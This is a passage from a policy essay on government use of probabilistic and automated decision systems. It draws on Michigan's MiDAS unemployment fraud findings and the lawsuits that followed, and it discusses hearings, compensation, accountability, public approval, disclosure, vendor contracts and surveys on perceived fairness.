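The cleaner also needs a chance to add facts, if possible before her payments stop. If she disputes the decision, the agency should keep paying her until someone resolves the case. The man in San Diego asked for a hearing six days after the county issued its notice, and the county continued his benefits until the hearing decision. He accepted that he might have to repay them if he lost. That risk could deter people without savings, so an agency should at least tell them how slowly it would recover the money.

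Whoever hears the dispute should decide the facts afresh, without the score, rather than only ask whether the first decision was reasonable. If the person affected wins, the agency has to return her money, cancel any penalty, and correct both its own records and what it told other public bodies. If her claim stays labelled as an overpayment, developers may use it to train the next version of the software, which will then learn to flag people like her.

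### Michigan's fraud findings

Nearly all of these protections failed in Michigan, where the Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a fraud detection system called MiDAS in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It made decisions using "logic trees", which are fixed rules. According to the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), these rules treated an unreturned questionnaire or certain multiple-choice answers as fraud.

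The system also relied on two inferences, neither of which involved machine learning. First, as *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* (2018), an earlier ruling in the same case, explains, MiDAS spread a claimant's pay for a whole quarter evenly over the weeks, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with annual income. People who truthfully reported weeks without pay therefore appeared to have concealed income. Second, MiDAS inferred an intention to deceive from silence or a ticked box.

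Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency could infer very little from a claimant's silence, because it posted its messages to online accounts that many people had stopped using. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes the case of Teddy Broe, who had collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency ruled that he had been ineligible, and he came to owe more than $8,000. He no longer checked his account and did not write to object until April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as too late. In November it decided in his favour, and it later returned the money.

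In December 2014 the agency accused Grant Bauserman of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He protested in time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, while the case was still open. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible all along and had concealed nothing.

The commonly quoted error rate of 93% comes from an early stage of the state's review. The Associated Press (2017) reported that rate for computer-only decisions in January 2017, after the state had checked 22,427 cases. It also reported that at least 20,000 people had been wrongly accused. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final figures and covers findings that nobody had appealed.

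| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85%, or about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44%, or about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70%, or about 44,100 |

Some people had several cases, so probably fewer than 44,100 people were affected. All the fraud cases from the period, including those the state upheld, involved 49,910 people.

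The table also shows that people took part in more than a third of these findings, although critics often describe the process as wholly automatic. The lower reversal rate for investigators doesn't prove that they corrected the software, because they may have received different kinds of cases. They also made the software's main mistake, which was relying on averaged wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to this mistake.

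Some people still owed money after a reversal. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The accusation of fraud was still false, and it carried penalties of up to four times the benefits.

### Nine years of litigation

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and an agreement in a federal lawsuit made the change formal in February 2017. By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million.

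Bauserman had sued in September 2015 on behalf of everyone in his position. The state argued that the claim was too late and that the unemployment statute already offered remedies. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process, because the statute gave them no adequate remedy. The dissenters thought the court should not have created such a claim.

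The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, by the claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, says more than 3,000 people will share the money. The average share is therefore less than $6,700, before any legal costs are deducted.

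The *Cahoo* case achieved less. A federal judge refused to let it proceed as a class action, which left four people suing for themselves. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law. Two contractors settled for $180,000 in total.

Another claim, filed in 2022, alleged that the state had made people repay money before their appeals were over. Gilman reports that the case led to a $55 million settlement, far more than waiting would have cost.

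### Why appeals miss most mistakes

People appealed only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases from the period, about 7%. The state's own review later reversed almost nine times that many findings. Correcting only the appealed cases would have left nearly all of these errors in place.

Appeals also gave a poor picture of the cases that nobody appealed. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions they heard. That figure covers all kinds of dispute, so it isn't directly comparable with the 70% of unappealed fraud findings that the state reversed. Even so, nobody could have inferred one from the other. People who appeal have at least seen the notice, and they are more likely to have kept their papers or found a lawyer. Gilman cites figures showing that 45% of Americans accused of food stamp fraud waive their right to a hearing, and that 67%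 do in Colorado. She attributes many of these waivers to the lack of a lawyer, though some of the people who waive may be guilty.

The burden of proof can decide an appeal. Dutch parents in the childcare benefits scandal had to prove their innocence without knowing what evidence was missing. Suppose 100 wrongly accused claimants appeal, and the old payslips have disappeared in 40 cases. If the agency has to prove an overpayment, all 100 win. If the claimants have to disprove it, 40 lose although they owe nothing, and the agency can count those cases as evidence that its software was right.

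### Correcting cases together

In 2016, Michigan reviewed more than 20,000 fraud findings made by computer alone. After Congressman Sander Levin raised concerns about the cases that staff had handled, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced a review of those too (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017).

The state also rightly took the burden of proof off the people affected. It reversed findings that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some people who had hidden income must have benefited. That was acceptable because the averaging rule should never have applied, and the alternative was to leave innocent people to find pay records several years old.

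An agency with a good audit trail can use a database query to find every case that relied on the averaging formula. If a risk model's errors have no common cause, the agency can still offer a new decision to everyone it acted against. In either case, someone independent should check a sample of the findings the agency upholds, because the agency is judging its own work.

Repayment should then be automatic, because the agency knows whom it took money from and how much. In the Bauserman settlement, by contrast, the Michigan Attorney General's *Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency False Fraud Class Action Deadline Nears* (2023) told people to register by 5 April 2023 and submit a claim by 14 April. People who had missed the original accusation could easily miss this notice too.

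But a refund often repairs little of the harm. In the first half of the review of cases in which staff had been involved, the state owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases, often because it had not yet collected any of the penalty. The people in those cases had still lived with the accusation and the debt. Bauserman got back all the money the state had taken, but that did not compensate him for the months he had gone without it.

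A government can also compensate people because its decision was wrong, without requiring proof of fault. The Dutch government promised parents up to 30,000 euros each, although Gilman reports that payment was slow and their debts kept growing. Such a scheme spares people the argument over constitutional rights that took years in Michigan. A flat sum will be too much for some people and far too little for someone who lost a home, so people with larger losses need a way to claim more. Someone who was overpaid but did nothing dishonest should get back the penalty, though not necessarily the overpaid benefit.

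Compensation would also change the agency's incentives. Suppose the agency stops payments on all 6,500 flagged claims, and the 4,900 people who owe nothing each wait two months for a correction. If compensation is 100 euros a month, the agency would owe them 980,000 euros. If the 1,600 real overpayments average 500 euros, it would recover at most 800,000 euros. The agency would lose money on the suspensions and have a reason to raise its threshold. It would also have a reason to deny its mistakes, so an independent body should decide who qualifies for compensation.

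### When a hearing helps

A hearing can catch errors that routine review of outputs misses, because the claimant brings facts that the software never had. Michigan's agency acknowledged that hearings often produce new facts, and 15% of the reversals in its interim review followed new information from a claimant. A hearing officer also has more than 90 seconds to consider a case and can replace the decision. If the cleaner brings her payslip, the officer can settle the bus fare question without understanding the risk model.

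A hearing fails if the officer presumes the computer is right, or if the claimant doesn't know the case against them. It also fails if the officer isn't independent. Gilman cites newspaper reports that managers at the Michigan agency complained about judges who criticised MiDAS, and that a senior official in the hearing system then pressured those judges. It fails, too, if nobody decides the case. The hearing office sent Bauserman's case back to the agency, which took his tax refund before it had looked at his evidence.

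Scholars disagree about how much to rely on hearings. Huq argues that a hearing officer is unlikely to discover a fault in the training data or in the choice of outcome to predict, and prefers better design and lawsuits about the system as a whole. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend an individual right to contest decisions, partly because it respects people's dignity. Gilman thinks Kaminski and Urban view actual hearings too favorably, since hearings can be confusing and demeaning, but she wants both individual and system-wide protections.

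To win, the cleaner needs only a finding that she wasn't overpaid, even though Huq is right that the hearing officer probably won't find the fault in the model. The people who never appealed do need someone to find the fault, so hearing officers should record why they reverse each decision and send those reasons to an official who can reopen similar cases. Michigan's judges complained about MiDAS repeatedly, and Gilman thinks the cases they had seen by 2014 were more than enough to alert the agency, but it kept the system running until August 2015. That delay would have been harder to justify under a rule requiring a search for similar cases after, say, ten reversals for the same reason.

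## Who answers for the system, and who approves it

A court or parliament has to know who chose a probabilistic system, who set its threshold and who had the power to stop it before it can hold a public body to account for that system. In 2014, when judges were already complaining about Michigan's fraud software, somebody could have switched it off, but not the staff who handled individual fraud cases.

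### When no official judged the case

Suppose the software stops the cleaner's payments overnight and no officer ever opens her file. The suspension is still the benefits agency's decision. An agency can have legal duties, lose a court case, pay compensation and correct its records, whether software or an officer carried out the last step. It answers for her suspension because people at the agency decided in advance what would happen to every claim with a score above 35%, including hers.

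An agency can't be fired, however, and taxpayers fund the compensation it pays. If only the agency is responsible, the people who made the decision may have no reason to decide differently next time.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, describes a case in which individual officials faced consequences. In 2020 the UK government cancelled A-level exams, which largely determine university places, because of the pandemic. An algorithm that did not use machine learning set grades from each school's past results, teachers' rankings of their students and earlier exam results. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Because the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, the public could connect the grades to particular people's choices. After protests,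 the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. The education secretary, whose instructions the regulator had followed, stayed in office for another year.

### One suspension, from parliament to caseworker

The table lists who could have to answer for the cleaner's suspension. The system owner is the official who runs the software day to day.

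| | What they controlled | What they must explain | To whom | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Whether the agency may suspend payments on suspicion | Why suspicion is enough | Voters and, in some countries, a constitutional court | Losing an election, or losing the law |
| Minister | The policy's aims and the relative weight of the two kinds of error | Why that weighting is right | Parliament | Loss of office |
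| Agency head | Adoption, threshold and staffing | Evidence that the system does less harm than the alternatives | Minister, auditors and courts | Dismissal, or a court order to stop and repay |
| System owner | Data, monitoring and updates | Error rates, and the response when they rose | Agency head and auditors | Discipline or removal from the role |
| Vendor | Design and testing of the model | Test results, known limits and changes | Agency and its auditors | Lost payment, damages or the end of the contract |
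| Caseworker | Checks he could make in the time he had | What he checked and why he decided as he did | Supervisor and hearing officer | Retraining, or discipline for carelessness |

Who should answer depends on what went wrong. If the software misread four-weekly pay as weekly pay, the vendor has to explain why its tests missed this, and the system owner has to explain why the agency accepted the software. If the scores were sound but the threshold was too low, the agency head and the minister should answer. If a caseworker ignored a payslip in the file, he has something to answer for if he had half an hour to review the case, but the agency head does if the caseworker had only 90 seconds.

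Holding one of these people responsible doesn't make the others less responsible, so the vendor's mistake doesn't excuse the official who failed to test for it. The agency should publish their names before the launch, because officials change jobs and litigation can be long (Michigan's lasted nine years).

### Why the software can't answer

Loi and Spielkamp, in *Towards accountability in the use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, use the term "imperfect delegation" for ways of handing a task to software that weaken human accountability. They name three: distributed responsibility, induced acceptance and acceptance through ignorance. At the benefits agency, responsibility would be distributed if the vendor, the system owner and the caseworker could each blame the other two. The agency might induce acceptance by giving the caseworker 300 files a day, and he might accept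 a score through ignorance if nobody had told him what it measured.

Loi and Spielkamp argue that a public body can answer to the public directly, by publishing information, or indirectly, by opening its systems to auditors. Some of the 16 guidelines on public-sector AI they analysed described a form of auditing, but they wanted more clarity about what entitles auditors to judge and what an audit is for. The purpose matters because an auditor who checks only whether a system saves money may approve one that is unlawful.

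Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because people mistakenly treat the software as responsible. They argue that accountability works through penalties, which work on people because people reliably care about their freedom, income and status. Developers who make software respond to a penalty can just as easily remove that response. Deleting a faulty model may protect the public, but they compare it to swatting a fly, which doesn't hold the fly responsible. Their argument doesn't depend on whether software could be conscious.

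Their framework has three rules:

1. Keep clear and just lines of accountability that end with people.
2. Make sure people can verify that the system works correctly.
3. Use AI only where it doesn't hinder an agency's legitimacy or its stewardship.

The first rule places every vendor and consultancy under an official who answers, through others, to elected politicians. That official needs real discretion as well as something to lose. Without discretion, the official is in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

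Officials can follow the second rule without understanding the mathematics. If software lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check the list by reading both documents. Schmitz and Bryson think such checks will remain feasible as long as people can read the laws that go into a bureaucracy and the results that come out. Their view is too optimistic about risk scores, which an agency can verify only in aggregate.

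In the third rule, legitimacy means faithfully carrying out the legislature's will, and stewardship means keeping the state stable over the long term. Officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and some will question or expose a harmful order. If one system replaces their judgment everywhere, a new government could redirect the whole agency very quickly. But differences between officials also mean that an asylum seeker's fate can depend on which judge hears the case. The rule doesn't specify how much variety to keep, though Schmitz and Bryson argue that most agencies are inefficient enough to improve legitimacy or stewardship without giving up the other.

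### Approval before use

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green proposes a two-stage process for high-stakes uses that would make leaders explain their decisions before anyone is harmed.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. Some uses, which for Green include police facial recognition, would be prohibited however accurate the software was. For other uses, the agency has to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests open to outside scrutiny. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it also needs evidence that people can provide it. Researchers would start with cheap online experiments on members of the public, then test the officials who would use the system. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor its reviewers after launch,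 for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body has approved it. Green offers two models. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the City Council's approval to use surveillance technology, and the council decides after discussing the department's report at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure for new regulations, which also requires an agency to respond to comments.

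The two models give the public very different amounts of power. Cambridge's council can refuse approval, while under notice and comment the agency makes the final decision, although a court may later strike it down. Only the Cambridge model clearly fits Green's requirement of approval.

If something went wrong, a signed justification would also shift the argument to whether the agency's leaders should have adopted the system, and people could examine the reasons those leaders gave. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) likewise urges American states to ask first whether to use AI at all, because too many leaders go straight to deciding how to use it.

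### What approval would cost

The evidence Green wants takes a lot of staff time to gather. At two hours per investigation, the trial of about 6,400 claims described earlier would take about 12,800 hours, or a year's work for about seven officers. A national benefits agency can spare that time for a system that stops people's income, but a small town can't do so for every tool it buys. Towns could share the results of one trial, but Green points out that officials' reactions to an algorithm depend on local details. Each town would still need to check a sample of its own cases.

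Delaying approval can cause harm or prevent it. In an earlier example, software reduced wrongful suspensions from 6,000 to 4,900 each time the agency checked its claims. If the agency checks monthly and approval takes six months, waiting causes 6,600 wrongful suspensions that the software would have avoided. If the software would instead have added 1,100 a month, waiting prevents 6,600. The agency can't know whether the software would reduce or increase wrongful suspensions until it has tested it, so it should use the approval period for a silent run.

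Updates are a harder problem because, if every change needed a vote, the agency might leave known faults in place rather than seek one. An elected body could instead approve limits, such as a maximum rate of wrongful flags for each group, and require a new vote only when the agency wants to exceed them or use the scores for another purpose.

The agency and its vendor are likely to capture the approval process because they write the report and hold the data, while councillors may lack the time and expertise to question it. An independent audit would help, as would a small budget for claimants' groups to hire their own expert. Without such measures, the best-prepared people at the hearing will usually be those who want the system approved.

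Many of the people affected won't take part. A woman who cleans offices in the evening can't attend an evening meeting, and an agency might mistake her absence for consent. Green concedes that public participation "remains an open challenge". Even full participation wouldn't protect everyone. If 5% of voters claim benefits, the other 95% could approve a low threshold for suspending them because they don't risk a wrongful suspension themselves. Claimants therefore need legal rights that a vote can't remove.

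Despite these weaknesses, approval by an elected body is worth requiring for systems that can take away someone's income, home or liberty. An agency that can't persuade a council after months of preparation is unlikely to have a good answer for a court later. For a tool that sorts incoming mail, an entry in a public register is enough.

### Justifying the system to the public

Both stages of Green's proposal come before launch. Pamuk is mainly concerned with what governments should explain afterwards, and criticises two common answers.

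One way to explain an algorithm's result is to tell people what would have changed it. This can help an individual, but it also gives the state power over them. If parents learned from an algorithm that moving house would let them keep their child, they would have little choice but to move, without knowing whether moving made the child safer. The other way is to publish technical details of the model. Most people can't interpret these, so they come to depend on experts, who often work for the companies that build such systems.

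Pamuk proposes a "system-level justification" instead. Officials would explain in ordinary language what they built the system to achieve, why they chose its target, how well it meets that target, and who gains and who loses. The public would judge these explanations by political as well as legal standards, through hearings, the press, protest and elections.

One of Pamuk's examples is the US State Department's 2025 "Catch and Revoke" policy, which used AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The press reported about 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half. A list of the phrases that triggered the software would mainly teach students what not to write. The public would learn more from how the department defined support for terrorism, which groups' posts the developers used as examples, and how many innocent students the department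 was prepared to expel to find one supporter.

Allegheny County shows why publishing information may not be enough. It was unusually open about its child protection tool and invited outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool treats Black families fairly. In Pamuk's view, county officials have never defended the value judgments behind the tool in a forum that reaches the families most affected.

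This kind of justification is the right one for a threshold or a choice of target, which an agency can't defend in a letter about one person's case. But the cleaner wouldn't learn from it that the agency had counted her bus fares as income, so she still needs reasons for her own case. This kind of justification also depends on an audience willing to punish a bad answer. A government with a secure majority can frankly justify treating an unpopular group badly and lose nothing.

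### Representatives of the people affected

The people a system affects could also have a permanent role in overseeing it. *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Anna Lenhart, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) models this role on the work of the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA recruits and trains patients to take part in decisions about how to design a drug trial, which outcomes to measure and which risks are acceptable. This involvement grew out of campaigns by patients during the AIDS epidemic.

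Lenhart proposes trying the idea for AI at two federal agencies. Representatives would join the General Services Administration when it buys systems for consequential decisions, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology when it develops standards. Congress could add similar programmes to new laws.

This deals with low participation better than an open meeting does, because representatives have training and a defined role. Someone who has lived on irregular pay might ask at the buying stage how the software handles a four-weekly wage, which a procurement officer might never think of. But a handful of people can't speak for every claimant, and they may come to share the agency's view. The proposal itself warns of "participation washing", or consulting people for show. The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because FDA patient representatives advise a regulator that can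 keep a drug off the market, whereas most AI systems need no such approval. Representatives would have more influence if they advised the body that votes under Green's proposal.

### Who gets to see what

All these proposals depend on disclosure, which agencies often resist by arguing that it would expose trade secrets or let people game the system. According to Cofone and Strandburg, New York City officials have used both arguments to withhold from parents details of the algorithm that assigns pupils to schools.

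Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold. The system must rely on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure. The disclosure must concern something people can change. The change must be worth the effort or expense. It must also improve the person's result without making them more deserving of it.

The cleaner can't change her age, so publishing the weight the system gives to age would not help her cheat. But if a recent change of address raises the score, a claimant could easily lower hers by delaying her report of a move, even though moving has no bearing on whether she was overpaid. The agency therefore has a reason to keep that weight from the public. If disclosing a weight led claimants to declare their pay more promptly, that would be an improvement rather than a form of gaming.

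The argument for trade secrets is that companies won't invest in software that rivals can copy. It has no force when a public body builds its own system, and little when the agency has paid a company to design one, because the price already covers the work. It is more plausible for a product that a company sells to many customers. Even then, Cofone and Strandburg think total secrecy is rarely justified, because different audiences can see different things. At the benefits agency, that could mean:

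- The public sees the system's purpose, its threshold and its error profile.
- The claimant also sees the facts and the rule behind her own decision.
- Independent auditors see the data, the code and the weights, under a duty of confidentiality.
- A court sees whatever it needs, if necessary under an order that keeps the material from competitors and the press.

Cofone and Strandburg regard disclosure to the public as the ideal and disclosure to other audiences as a supplement. Every intermediary has its own interests, so the public needs to know who pays the auditors.

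### Contracts with vendors

An agency can't show auditors what its vendor refuses to hand over, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Many public bodies have little power even then. A participant in *Fault Lines* described English councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when they ask for changes. The study also cites figures showing that Microsoft has won contracts worth more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as the next supplier, Palantir. Councils could demand better terms if they bought together.

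The contract should let the agency's auditors run their own test cases, examine the logs and see the vendor's test results. It should give them the same rights over subcontractors, including the company that supplies any language model the vendor uses. These rights should continue after the contract ends, because claimants may sue years later.

Notice of changes matters most for software that runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor could replace the model overnight and the agency might learn of it only from a rise in complaints. A contract could require the vendor to give 60 days' notice and keep the old version available in the meantime, so that the agency can run both versions on the same claims. The contract should also cover what happens if the vendor withdraws the product or goes out of business, since Schmitz and Bryson warn that an agency that depends on one supplier is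 open to pressure from it.

Each party should be liable for what it controls. If the vendor promised calibrated scores but only 60% of claims with a score of 90% contain an overpayment, the vendor should pay for the resulting harm. If the agency set the threshold too low, the agency should pay. The claimant shouldn't have to work out which of them was at fault, so the agency should compensate her first and then recover what it can from the vendor.

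Caps on liability can leave taxpayers paying for a vendor's mistakes. Compensating 4,900 people at 200 euros each costs 980,000 euros. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to an annual fee of 300,000 euros, taxpayers have to pay the remaining 680,000 euros, even if the vendor was entirely at fault.

### Which procedures people consider fair

Public approval depends partly on whether people think the way a decision is made is fair. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reports a study in which 1,598 Americans recruited online read about three government decisions: where police should search people for weapons, which pupils a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures, applied to all three decisions, and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

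| Procedure | Average fairness | Average expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Official uses an algorithm but always does a separate analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Official usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred an official who always did a separate analysis, and liked the algorithm alone least. But the differences were small. The largest gap in fairness had an effect size (r) of 0.155, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. All four averages were above the midpoint of 4. There was no significant difference between an official working alone and one who usually followed the algorithm.

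The type of official also mattered. In the policing example, participants rated a police officer deciding alone at 4.51 and the algorithm alone at 4.50. The participants were mostly men and mostly under 45, and they answered before ChatGPT existed, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, based on one that Amsterdam had proposed. They first interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then surveyed 223 others. In one version of the survey, software decided whether to send the owner a warning letter, while in the other a civil servant judged the software's output and decided.

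Participants rated the process as more able and more benevolent when a civil servant was involved. These effects were large, with the civil servant's involvement accounting for 32% of the variation in perceived ability and 18% in perceived benevolence. But the average benevolence rating was below the midpoint with or without a civil servant. Neither the type of software (fixed rules or probabilities) nor the source of its data significantly affected how much integrity participants saw in the process. Participants who saw more ability and integrity also considered the process fairer.

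The survey varied whether a person took part, but not that person's experience or character, so it can't show what kind of reviewer people trust. Earlier studies that Yurrita and colleagues review had mixed results, and two found no significant difference in fairness between software alone and software with a human supervisor. The American and Amsterdam studies used imaginary cases, and a claimant who has just lost her income may feel differently from their participants.

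### Why a reviewer who adds nothing can still reassure people

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that expected accuracy partly explained why people preferred an official who works with an algorithm. In the experiments described earlier, people working with an algorithm made fewer mistakes than people working alone, but often not fewer than the algorithm alone.

But accuracy didn't explain why people disliked algorithms deciding alone. In the Amsterdam interviews, people said that a human making the final decision can show empathy and consideration. Someone may also want a chance to persuade the decision-maker, or to know that the decision-maker has something to lose. These are reasonable things to want, and an accurate machine doesn't provide them.

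A token reviewer doesn't provide them either. An officer with 83 seconds for a file can't listen to the cleaner, and if he isn't allowed to release her payment, persuading him won't help her. But survey participants know only what the researchers tell them about the reviewer. An agency could therefore win acceptance by adding an officer without disclosing how little he does. The American participants tolerated an official who usually follows the algorithm, which suggests that the agency might not even have to hide this.

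Public acceptance can't settle whether a public body is entitled to use a probabilistic system to make decisions. People may approve of a procedure because they misunderstand it, or because its mistakes harm other people. They may also dislike a legitimate procedure, as many people dislike tax audits. Accuracy can't settle the question either, because it doesn't give the agency legal authority or show how serious a wrongful suspension is.

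Surveys are still useful because people who think a procedure is unfair may be less willing to cooperate with it. An agency that wants to cite public support should give a random half of the respondents a full description of its procedure, including how many seconds the officer spends on each file and how many of the system's errors the officer corrects. If support is much lower in that half, the public had approved of a procedure the agency doesn't use.
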